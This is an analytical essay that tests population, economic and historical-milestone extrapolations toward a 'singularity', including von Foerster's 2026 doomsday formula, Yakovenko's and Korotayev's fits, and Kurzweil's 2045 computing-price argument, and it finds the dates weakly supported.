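Dorn was wrong about the speed. The table compares the formula with the actual population and gives the growth rate the formula requires.

| Date | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% a year |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% a year |
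| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% a year |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion | Infinite |

In 1987 the world still had more people than the formula predicted. The prediction did not exceed the actual population until about 1993, halfway between the article's publication and its doomsday date.

The growth *rate* had begun to fall much earlier. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) puts its peak at 2.1 per cent in 1970, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) relays a figure of about 2.3 per cent in 1963. On either account, the rate peaked while the population was still above the doomsday equation's prediction, and more than twenty years passed before the population fell below it. In 1987, the population total alone would still have seemed to support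 the equation, although the acceleration it described had already stopped.

The growth rate fell because people began to have fewer children. Von Foerster's quantity *a* combines births and deaths, and cooperation can raise it by keeping more people alive. But the death rate cannot fall below zero, so *a* can keep rising only if people have more babies. Instead, parents in much of the world chose smaller families as children became more likely to survive and as schooling, city life and contraception spread. Demographers call this sequence, in which deaths fall first and births later, the demographic transition. Larger populations may well solve more problems, but the coalition argument also relied on the false assumption that people would use the gains to multiply.

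Critics pointed out in the 1960s that the population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. The formula breaks this limit in about May 2025, but the growth it requires is impossible even earlier, in mid-2023. Even if nobody died, that growth rate would require 29 births for every 100 people in a year, and only about a quarter of people are women of childbearing age.

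By 2026 the global birth rate had fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for, although no world authority had installed a peoplo-stat. The population was still growing because people were living longer than in 1960 and the large generations born in recent decades were having children.

Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* cites two specialists who judged the formula less harshly than Dorn did. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev called its agreement with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century extraordinary. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in Science, thought the mathematics was valid but that it was a mistake to treat temporary demographic changes as a timeless law. His diagnosis seems right, because the hyperbola, unlike a physical law, depended on how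 many children people wanted, which changed within a generation.

### Friday the thirteenth

On the day, Kosmo reported that about 8.3 billion people were alive and that von Foerster would have been 115. IBTimes UK told readers that the date was a mathematical projection, not evidence that the world would end. It contrasted the forecast, which used population statistics, with the 2012 scare, which rested on a modern reading of an ancient calendar. That contrast is fair for the year, but the choice of day was no more scientific than in 2012. Von Foerster chose his birthday, and the man who settled on the 2012 date chose a solstice.

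The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, von Foerster's birthplace, held a two-day "Doomsday Conference" to mark the occasion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes researchers laughing at the forecast, then debating whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. People now worried about a singularity caused by self-improving machines rather than by crowding. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, was more concerned that AI would worsen existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality.

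### A peak instead of an explosion

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, revisited the hyperbola using population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* instead of *N*, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero, so anyone can check the fit with a ruler.

The line does not extend over all of history, although von Foerster had assumed it did. Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, then a slow acceleration until about 1700. Growth then quadrupled in speed, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000 a hyperbola fits the data well and reaches infinity in 2030. After 2000 the points bend away from the line and do not reach zero.

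Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examined growth rates instead of totals and found the hyperbola over much the same period, from about 1680. They place the singularity in 2026 and the break in about 1966. An earlier break is expected, because a growth rate responds to falling fertility long before the total does. Since that break, they report, the growth rate has declined as if the world were moving away from a singularity in 1919. The 1919 date should not be taken too seriously, because they smoothed scattered estimates into a series of 206 points before calculating the rates, and they allow that the date may be accidental.

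Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak. Near the critical year he changes the formula to

*N* = 263 billion / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

where *t* is the year. Decades before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve is close to a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term vanishes, leaving 263/32, or a maximum of about 8.2 billion people. The population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

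The United Nations' 2024 projections estimate that world population will peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) gives the UN's median figures as 8.23 billion for 2025 and 9.66 billion for 2050. Yakovenko's formula gives about 7.0 billion for 2050, about 2.7 billion fewer than the UN's figure.

The UN's projection is better supported, at least for the next few decades. Its 2025 figure already equals Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion, and the population was still growing by nearly 0.9 per cent a year. He used World Bank numbers, which run slightly lower, but at that rate they would soon reach his maximum too. The UN also works from births and deaths by age and country, so it accounts for the many young people who have yet to have children, while his formula ignores age. He borrowed the square root in it from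 quantum physics, and it forces the peak to fall in exactly the year of the former singularity. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the hyperbola by a different rule, which makes the population level off and never decline. The hyperbola itself provides no basis for choosing between such rules.

Yakovenko has a reasonable argument that the growth had to break at about this time. In a hyperbola the time scale of growth shrinks year by year, and he doubts that it can become much shorter than a human life. He also notes that the UN has been moving its expected population peak closer to the present, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of history. The UN projects a delay of more than fifty years, which would be harder to dismiss.

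### Fitting the economy

Even if population no longer follows the curve, the economy might, since output per person can rise when population does not. Johansen and Sornette applied the same mathematics to world population, world economic output and several stock market indices, and estimated a common critical date of 2052, give or take 10 years.

The data fix the date less precisely than the error range suggests. When Johansen and Sornette set the population singularity at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration. When they instead estimated the date from the data, the best fit was 2078. The same procedure gave 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. They explain that very different solutions fit almost equally well because the data points are few and noisy. To narrow the range, they added waves to the curve that shorten as the critical date approaches. They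 acknowledge that an extra degree of freedom is bound to improve a fit.

Johansen and Sornette interpreted 2052 as the centre of a change of regime, and took the slowdown in growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had already begun. This interpretation is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because faster growth would have supported the singularity and slower growth is also expected near it.

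The economist Robin Hanson, from whom Johansen and Sornette got their figures for world output, fitted a different curve to much the same history in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He describes three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the economy grows exponentially, so output never becomes infinite. Each new mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and each multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. If the pattern continued, he suggested, a new mode might appear within the next century, and the economy might then double in a matter of days.

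Hanson called the evidence for this weak, and it is, because the pattern consists of only two transitions. His model is still a useful check on the hyperbolas. A series of exponentials, each much steeper than the last, looks much like a smooth acceleration when there are only a few rough estimates per thousand years. Precise population data begin only in about 1950, as Drozd-Rzoska and her colleagues point out, and estimates of ancient output are rougher still. But a hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up now, whereas Hanson's model allows it to stay steady until something sets off the next mode. The two accounts differ most clearly over the recent period, when growth has not accelerated.

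David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to build uncertainty into the model itself. It covers world output over twelve thousand years. As in von Foerster's equation, the growth rate rises with size, but Roodman adds random shocks at every moment, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single path. In half of them, output reaches infinity by about 2047.

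Roodman did not take the infinity literally either. He took it as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and when he added natural resources to the model, the economy could collapse as well as explode. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. The random shocks in his model are short-lived disturbances around an unchanging rule. If the fall in fertility changed that rule, the model's median date of 2047 is based on a process that no longer operates.

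### Could AI restart the feedback?

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). For most of history, he argues, more wealth meant more food, which supported more people, some of whom had ideas that created more wealth. This cycle broke when extra wealth stopped leading to extra people in rich societies.

Yakovenko's equations show why this matters so much. He pairs the population *N* with a quantity *F*, which stands for accumulated knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Each raises the growth rate of the other:

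*N*′ = *FN*/*b* and *F*′ = *FN*/*c*

where *b* and *c* are constants. Together they run to infinity at a finite date. But if *N* stops growing, the second equation says only that *F* grows at a constant percentage rate. Knowledge is then merely exponential, and the date disappears.

Alexander argues that AI could restore the date. If machines can do research, a richer world can buy more researchers without anyone having more children. Their discoveries make the world richer, so it can buy still more machines. In the equation for *F*, the number of people is then replaced by the number of researchers, which is proportional to *F*. This makes *F*′ proportional to *F*², so *F* again grows hyperbolically.

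The conclusion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each advance makes the next one harder, so that *F*′ is proportional to the number of researchers times *F*^(1 − β), where β measures the added difficulty. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to *F*, the exponent φ is 2 − β, and growth is hyperbolic only if β is below 1. So an argument that AI will cause hyperbolic growth must show that AI speeds up research enough to keep outpacing the rising difficulty.

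The machines would also have to replace researchers rather than assist them. If one necessary step still requires a person, the supply of people limits the whole process, however many machines there are. Zaccone and his colleagues find a similar condition for physical labour in their model of humanoid robots. Robots that help build robots produce self-amplifying growth only if they add new ones faster than old ones wear out. The date when robots might outnumber people varies greatly between their scenarios, and they consider the condition for growth a more robust result.

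For the period since 1700, Yakovenko identifies *F* with the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, because he thinks fossil fuels made the rapid growth possible. Carbon dioxide and population rose in proportion for three centuries, but this doesn't show which drove the other, or whether industrial knowledge drove both. If energy was the main cause, extra researchers, human or artificial, would restore the old acceleration only if they also found a way to expand the energy supply at the same pace.

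Any such feedback loop also has a minimum cycle time. For population, it was the nine months of a pregnancy, and in practice the decades a child takes to grow up. Copying software takes almost no time, but building chip factories and power stations takes years, and some experiments cannot be sped up. AI-driven growth would have to fall below a hyperbolic curve as its doubling time approached the length of the slowest of these steps, though it could still produce an enormous change before then.

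Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support the dates 2047 or 2052. Those dates come from data on centuries when the researchers were people and their number depended on births. A loop that runs on machines would start when machines became able to do the research, and we can't get that date from a curve fitted to past population or output.

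## Do the milestones of history converge on a date?

Several writers have tried to date the singularity from the turning points of history, which are harder to measure than population or economic output. They list events such as the origin of life, the first stone tools, and the invention of agriculture and the computer. Then they measure the gaps between successive events and extrapolate to the date when the gaps shrink to zero. Most of their dates fall between 2004 and 2040.

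### How shrinking gaps produce a date

Suppose turning points fall in the years 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half as long as the one before. If the gaps keep halving, infinitely many more fit into the 125 years up to 2000, just as infinitely many shrinking doubling times fit into a limited period in hyperbolic growth.

Any constant rate of shrinkage gives a finite date, not just halving. If each gap is *r* times as long as the last, and *r* is less than 1, then all the gaps after one of length *g* add up to *gr*/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.9, the gaps after the 125-year one add up to 1,125 years, and the date moves to 3000.

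The rate of turning points, which is one divided by the gap, follows a hyperbola. When gaps halve, each one takes up half of the time that remains, so the rate is 2 divided by the time remaining. In general it is

*y* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*)

where *t*\* is the date of convergence and *C* depends on how fast the gaps shrink.

### From the Milky Way to the internet

The best known example is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart plots the time from each event to the next. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), Andrey Korotayev traced the data for one version of the chart to the physicist Theodore Modis. That version's 27 entries run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the human genome in about 1995.

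Korotayev, who works at HSE University in Moscow, turned each gap into a rate and looked for the date that gave the best fit. He got

*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

where *y* is the number of turning points per year. The formula gives about one turning point per century around 1829, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per hundred million years 200 million years ago. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, whereas the best exponential curve accounts for only 28 per cent. Kurzweil nevertheless calls the acceleration exponential, and he did not calculate a date from the chart. His 2045 comes from trends in computing.

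Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a similar list at almost the same time as Modis, though neither knew of the other's work. Panov's 20 "biospheric revolutions" begin with the origin of life and end with the information revolution in 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) proposes that they all follow one law. According to slides by Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, each gap between revolutions is the previous one divided by 2.67, and the gaps shrink to zero in 2004.

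Panov also extended his law backwards. It implied that chemical evolution had gone on for 5 to 7 billion years before life appeared on Earth, which is longer than the Earth has existed. He therefore suggested that this chemistry had taken place across the galaxy, which is a lot to infer from the spacing of events on a list. Korotayev fitted his own type of curve to the same events and got 1.886/(2027 − *t*)^1.01, which puts the singularity in 2027, 23 years from Panov's date.

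*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, begins with a series of milestones in computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers followed a century after that, and the World Wide Web came half a century later, in 1990. Schmidhuber expected the next radical change by 2015 and thought the series would converge between 2030 and 2040.

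He then found the same pattern in human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and allowing an error of about 10 per cent on each date. He calls the point of convergence Omega.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Some of Schmidhuber's events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
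| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Printing in Europe, voyages of exploration |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, first spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

A companion article, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), puts the next point at around 2020, when many computers would have more raw computing power than a human brain. The point after that is around 2030, and Schmidhuber asks whether self-improving programs will then set off a runaway evolution of "superminds".

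### An S-curve through the same events

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from the list that Kurzweil borrowed. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) returns to an analysis he first published in 2002. His version has 28 milestones because it starts with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out. He assumes that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. The complexity it adds is then proportional to one divided by that length, the quantity Korotayev calls the rate.

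Modis plots complexity against each milestone's number in the list instead of its calendar date. If complexity grows by a constant percentage from one milestone to the next, it follows an exponential curve on his graph. In calendar time, the gaps between milestones then shrink by a constant factor, so the milestones converge on a date.

Modis fitted both this exponential and an S-curve. The two curves fit the data about equally well except at the last point, which covers 1950 to 1995 and lies below the exponential. If the S-curve is right, complexity has now peaked and the gaps between milestones will lengthen.

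| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

If the exponential were right, all the later milestones would have occurred by about 2022. Modis judges that none of the five has, since nothing after 1995 compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He suggests that advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering, together with a crewed mission to Mars, might make up the 2033 milestone. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who supplied one of Modis's thirteen data sets, had a bleaker idea of the next two milestones, which was that people would devastate the environment and then disappear.

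Both curves give explicit dates, which is useful, but Modis is the only judge of whether a milestone has occurred. Someone else might count the smartphone or the AI systems of the 2020s. Korotayev's formula has the same problem. Starting from 1995, it requires further turning points in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Nobody defined a turning point in advance, so a supporter could nominate something for each year and a sceptic could reject them all.

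The evidence for a slowdown is also weak, because the choice between the two curves depends heavily on one gap. Modis adds a theoretical argument that the world's complexity will rise and fall like that of cream mixing into coffee, where the pattern is simple at first, complicated halfway through and simple again at the end. But the coffee cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the sun, and Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the argument gives no reason to expect the peak in our lifetimes.

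Korotayev calculated a date from Kurzweil's data, but like the man who compiled them, he expects a slowdown rather than an explosion. His main reason is that world population stopped growing hyperbolically decades before the predicted date. He interprets 2027 and 2029 as marking an inflexion point and thinks the deceleration has already begun.

### The last few entries fix the date

The older events contribute almost nothing to the date, even though the data span four billion years and give it to within a few years. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, and the singularity by about one part in five million. Only the most recent gaps are short enough to distinguish between the two dates.

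The last gap in Panov's list is the 41 years from 1950 to 1991. In Korotayev's fit to that list, each gap is roughly the time from its start to the singularity divided by 1.886, so this gap alone implies a singularity in 1950 + 1.886 × 41, or 2027. If Panov had ended the list with the completion of the human genome sequence in 2003 instead of the collapse of the Communist bloc, the same calculation would give 2050.

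With the constant 2.054, the gap from 1900 to 1950 in Modis's list implies a date of 2003, while the next and last gap, from 1950 to 1995, implies 2042. The fitted date of 2029 is a compromise among such values, and its precision is little evidence of how well the list determines it.

### Who picks the milestones?

Nine of Modis's 28 milestones fall within the last 11,000 years, which is less than a millionth of the period his list covers. Recent times may have been more eventful, but we also know far more about them. Panov describes the first 2 to 2.5 billion years of life as free of great shocks. Any shocks in that period would have affected microbes, which left few traces, so we can't tell whether the period was quiet or just poorly recorded.

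An author must also decide which events to group together. Modis's entry for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Treating these as separate milestones would create gaps of only a few years and bring the date much closer. Schmidhuber's entry for about 1400 includes both the Mongol Empire and the Reformation, which were more than two centuries apart, although his 10 per cent margin of error allows only 64 years either way.

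The dates are flexible too. Schmidhuber places the origin of zero around 520 BC and Modis around AD 560. Modis dates the control of fire to 325,000 years ago, and Panov puts it at roughly twice that. In his 2024 table, Modis dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. Korotayev considers the agriculture date a misprint for 11,000, and the corrected list swaps the two. This leaves the set of dates unchanged, and the curve fits equally well. The fit uses only the dates of the events, so it can't show that they were important.

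### Why many lists look straight

The main evidence for the hyperbola is a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten and a hyperbola becomes a straight line. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows that both Modis's and Panov's milestones lie close to a straight line on such a plot.

But the two axes are not independent. The horizontal axis shows the time remaining before the singularity. The vertical axis shows the rate of events, calculated as one divided by the gap to the next event, and that gap is part of the time remaining. If every gap is between a tenth and nine-tenths of the time remaining, every rate is between about 1.1 and 10 divided by that time. Despite this wide range, the points will cluster around a straight line on a plot that covers eight or more powers of ten. In the list that Korotayev analysed,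 the gaps range from 34 to 75 per cent of the time left before 2029.

Suppose someone picked 27 dates at random between 10 billion years ago and 1995, with an equal chance of landing in each power of ten. By a rough calculation, a straight line would typically account for about 97 per cent of the variation in their rates. For the real lists the figure is 99.9 per cent, because their entries are more evenly spaced than random dates. History may have produced this regularity, but an author could also produce it unintentionally by looking for one major event in each era and merging events that seem too close together.

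Dates spread evenly over time would not produce this line, because the gaps between them would not shrink. So we need to explain why people who list turning points choose about as many from the last thousand years as from the nine thousand years before that.

### A forecast from 1525

Schmidhuber suggests that his own list may converge only because individual memories and history books give equal space to periods that double in length as they recede into the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. If each period contributes one milestone, the gaps between milestones halve as they approach the writer's own time, whenever the writer lives.

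Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notices Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By the same argument that leads to 2040, this historian would expect history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber points out that the historians behind Kurzweil's charts are all contemporary and so probably share a bias. He also discloses a personal bias. He was born in 1963, would very much like to witness Omega, and perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040.

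Henry Adams is a real example, unlike the invented historian of 1525. Fisher and Severini trace his "Law of Acceleration" to 1904. According to Korotayev, Adams's 1909 calculations gave 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. The 1921 date is the kind of error that Schmidhuber's explanation predicts, since it puts the convergence only twelve years ahead of Adams. The 2025 date is more than a century ahead and close to the modern dates, so Adams's case doesn't settle the matter.

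A better test would be to fit the same curve to chronologies that people wrote in, say, 1600 and 1800. If they converged on the early seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries, the pattern would come from the authors' position in time. Cutting a modern list off at 1500 would not work, because its author has left out events that seemed momentous at the time but that we have since forgotten.

The memory explanation is compatible with real acceleration, and population and output did grow faster and faster for centuries. But if people tend to remember history this way, their lists would converge near their own time even without any acceleration, so the convergence can't be evidence for a singularity.

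### Do independent lists agree?

Defenders such as Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reply that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev, who also takes the milestone pattern seriously, shows that this is wrong. Graeme Snooks, the Australian, did not calculate a singularity. Panov, the Russian, got 2004, and Kurzweil, the American, did not extrapolate the curve.

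Korotayev makes a stronger version of the argument. He had many objections to how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and began to take their lists seriously only when he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. Modis relied on English-language works by Western scientists, while Panov used mostly Russian works and translations, and their original source lists do not overlap. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists of events.

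This rules out copying but not a shared bias. Both men wrote shortly after 2000, tried to cover billions of years in about two dozen entries, and used a record that is sparser for earlier periods. These reasons alone could have led them to the same curve, and the differences between their lists make this more likely. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and few of them match. If the lists measured real turning points, two careful authors should have agreed on them much more closely.

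The closeness of 2027 and 2029 is also less surprising because both lists have an entry at 1950 and the next one in the 1990s, and these last entries influence the date most.

Korotayev finds further support in von Foerster's population curve, which has nearly the same exponent and date, though he admits that the matching dates owe much to coincidence. He regards population and milestones as two aspects of a single process. Bellina and colleagues disagree because the total number of people goes to infinity hyperbolically in the population curve, whereas in the milestone curve the rate of milestones does. The total number of milestones rises much more slowly, as a logarithm.

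Bellina and colleagues' own model explains the milestones as new combinations of existing things. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things available, *M*, so new things appear at a rate proportional to *e*^(β*M*), where β is a constant. The rate then increases in proportion to its own square, which produces a hyperbola. But the model reaches infinity only if time is continuous. If time advances in separate steps, growth is still explosive but the total remains finite at every step. The gap between the two versions widens as the supposed singularity approaches, so the researchers warn against using the fitted values for long-term predictions.

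## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil derived 2045 from the falling price of computing. He estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and projected how much the world would buy each year. He placed the singularity in the year when that year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. The date therefore depends on that threshold and on how fast prices fall.

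### The calculation

Kurzweil's argument for 2045 takes up only a couple of pages of *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it step by step, and the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a price formula to check it against.

Kurzweil puts the capacity of one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he thinks a computer would need to reproduce the function of every brain region. Simulating each connection would take about 10¹⁹, which he gets by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal. He multiplies the lower figure by a population of 10 billion to get 10²⁶ for the whole human race.

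Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 alone to buy that much. A trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

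The appendix formula for *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

log *S* = 6 × 3.4^((*year* − 1900)/100) − 11

where log *S* is the power of ten. For the year 2000 it gives 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second.

| Figure in the calculation | Elsewhere in the book |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ for one brain | 10¹⁶ for its functions, 10¹⁹ for every connection |
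| 10²⁶ for all people | The same |
| $1 trillion a year by 2030 | The appendix has spending at about $1 trillion already in 2005; the main text has it at just over $100 billion |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s | The formula gives 10¹⁷ in 2026 and about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ in 2032 |
| $1,000 buys 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s | The formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 2045 and reaches 10²⁶ in about 2049 |

Kurzweil's formula therefore supports 2049 better than 2045. A four-year difference matters little in a forecast this rough, and the date would be about 2046 if the world spent ten trillion dollars a year instead of one trillion. A larger problem is how fast prices would have to fall between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s.

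### The law of accelerating returns

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, which takes about thirty doublings. Over thirteen years, that means one doubling about every five months, or almost a fivefold improvement every year. Kurzweil also gives a higher estimate for the early 2030s, apparently to allow for specialised chips, which he thought could be a thousand times more cost-effective. From that estimate, reaching 10²⁶ would take twenty doublings, or one about every eight months.

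Kurzweil did not usually claim that prices would fall as fast as the first of these figures implies. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology doubled its power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. A billionfold increase over that period averages one doubling every ten months. In the appendix formula, the doubling time shrinks from about ten months in 2032 to a little over eight months in 2045.

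He expected doubling times to shrink because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. The appendix puts this into equations, where *V* is the computing power that a given sum buys and *W* is the knowledge of how to build computers:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and *W*′ = *c*₂*V*

Together, these equations make the growth of knowledge proportional to knowledge itself, so knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds *N*, the resources that people put into computing, so the second equation becomes *W*′ = *c*₂*NV*. The percentage growth rate of *W* is now proportional to *N*, and because *N* grows exponentially, that rate does too. He calls this double exponential growth.

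A double exponential eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil considers hyperbolic growth in the appendix but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the double exponential fits the data.

The equations assume that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If ideas get harder to find, *W* grows more slowly. So the law depends on the historical record, which Kurzweil summarised in 2005 as a doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by then.

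### What prices have done since 2005

By Kurzweil's own figures, the acceleration has not continued. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when the earlier book came out. He gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave in 2005.

The appendix formula predicted an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the 11,200 that Kurzweil reports. The formula reaches 11,200 in 2019, so prices were about four years behind it by 2023. Kurzweil still writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." That is fair if the schedule requires only rapid exponential growth. But his formula requires the growth to speed up, and by his own account it is slower than the pace he started from.

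These figures may also overstate the trend. Kurzweil's graph follows the best price achieved, not the typical one. AI chips also get some of their speed by using less precise numbers, so the result depends on what counts as a calculation. At one doubling every sixteen months, the thirty doublings between his two figures would take forty years instead of thirteen.

Better software might make up some of the difference, since halving the number of operations a program needs speeds it up as much as doubling the speed of the chip. Closing the whole gap would require software efficiency to double about every eight months for thirteen years, on top of the improvement in chips.

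Such software gains don't belong in this calculation as Kurzweil set it up, though it is fair to count them when asking what AI can do for a given price. His threshold compares the raw speed of machines with that of brains, and by choosing 10¹⁶ over 10¹⁹ he has already assumed that software can match the brain with a thousandth of the computation. He also treats adequate software as a separate requirement, so including these gains would count some of the same progress twice. The appendix confuses the matter by listing a faster algorithm among the advances that raise *V*, although the data are machine speeds per dollar, which better programs don't change.

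### Why a billion times?

Kurzweil explains his choice of threshold only briefly. He thought intelligence would not have expanded profoundly enough by the early 2030s, but would have once it exceeded human brains a billionfold. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the expansion by the early 2030s should not already be disruptive. A billionfold excess might be an upper bound on the level at which something drastic should happen, but that doesn't give a date for the event.

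The next table shows how much depends on this choice. It assumes spending of a trillion dollars a year throughout. The last column multiplies the formula's value for 2005 by 11,200 to get a value for 2023, then doubles that value every sixteen months.

| A year's new computing power, compared with all human brains | Appendix formula | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2033 |
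| 1,000 times | 2034 | 2046 |
| 1 million times | 2042 | 2060 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 | 2073 |

Lowering the threshold to a thousand would keep the date near 2045. The argument is consistent with that threshold but gives no reason to choose it.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers produced in one year with all existing brains, when he should have used all the computers in operation. The error is small. If production doubles every sixteen months, or grows by 68 per cent a year, all the computers ever made have about two and a half times the capacity of the latest year's output. Counting them all would bring the date forward by less than two years.

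A more serious problem is that Kurzweil's threshold measures computing power, while his conclusion is about intelligence. He argues that machines have advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time. But a machine can have some advantages without being better overall, and nobody has shown that a billion times more computing produces a billion times more intelligence, or even explained what that would mean.

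### Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. In 2005 he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he thought it would arrive in time because brain-scanner resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But having more data doesn't necessarily mean understanding the brain better, and AI Impacts notes that he never converted this progress into a number of years.

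Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in *Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that to get software for human-level AI, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in time for 2045 would require scientific progress to accelerate massively. Allen and Greaves instead expected progress to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a system as intricate as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work.

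In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. According to *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil answered the objection that his law was not a law of physics by comparing it with the laws of thermodynamics. The behaviour of a whole gas is predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

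The comparison with a gas is poor because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules that follow fixed rules, while the record of computing consists of only five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, developed by firms that could change their plans. Computing has survived four changes of technology, which is some evidence that it will survive another, but not evidence of how fast the next technology will improve.

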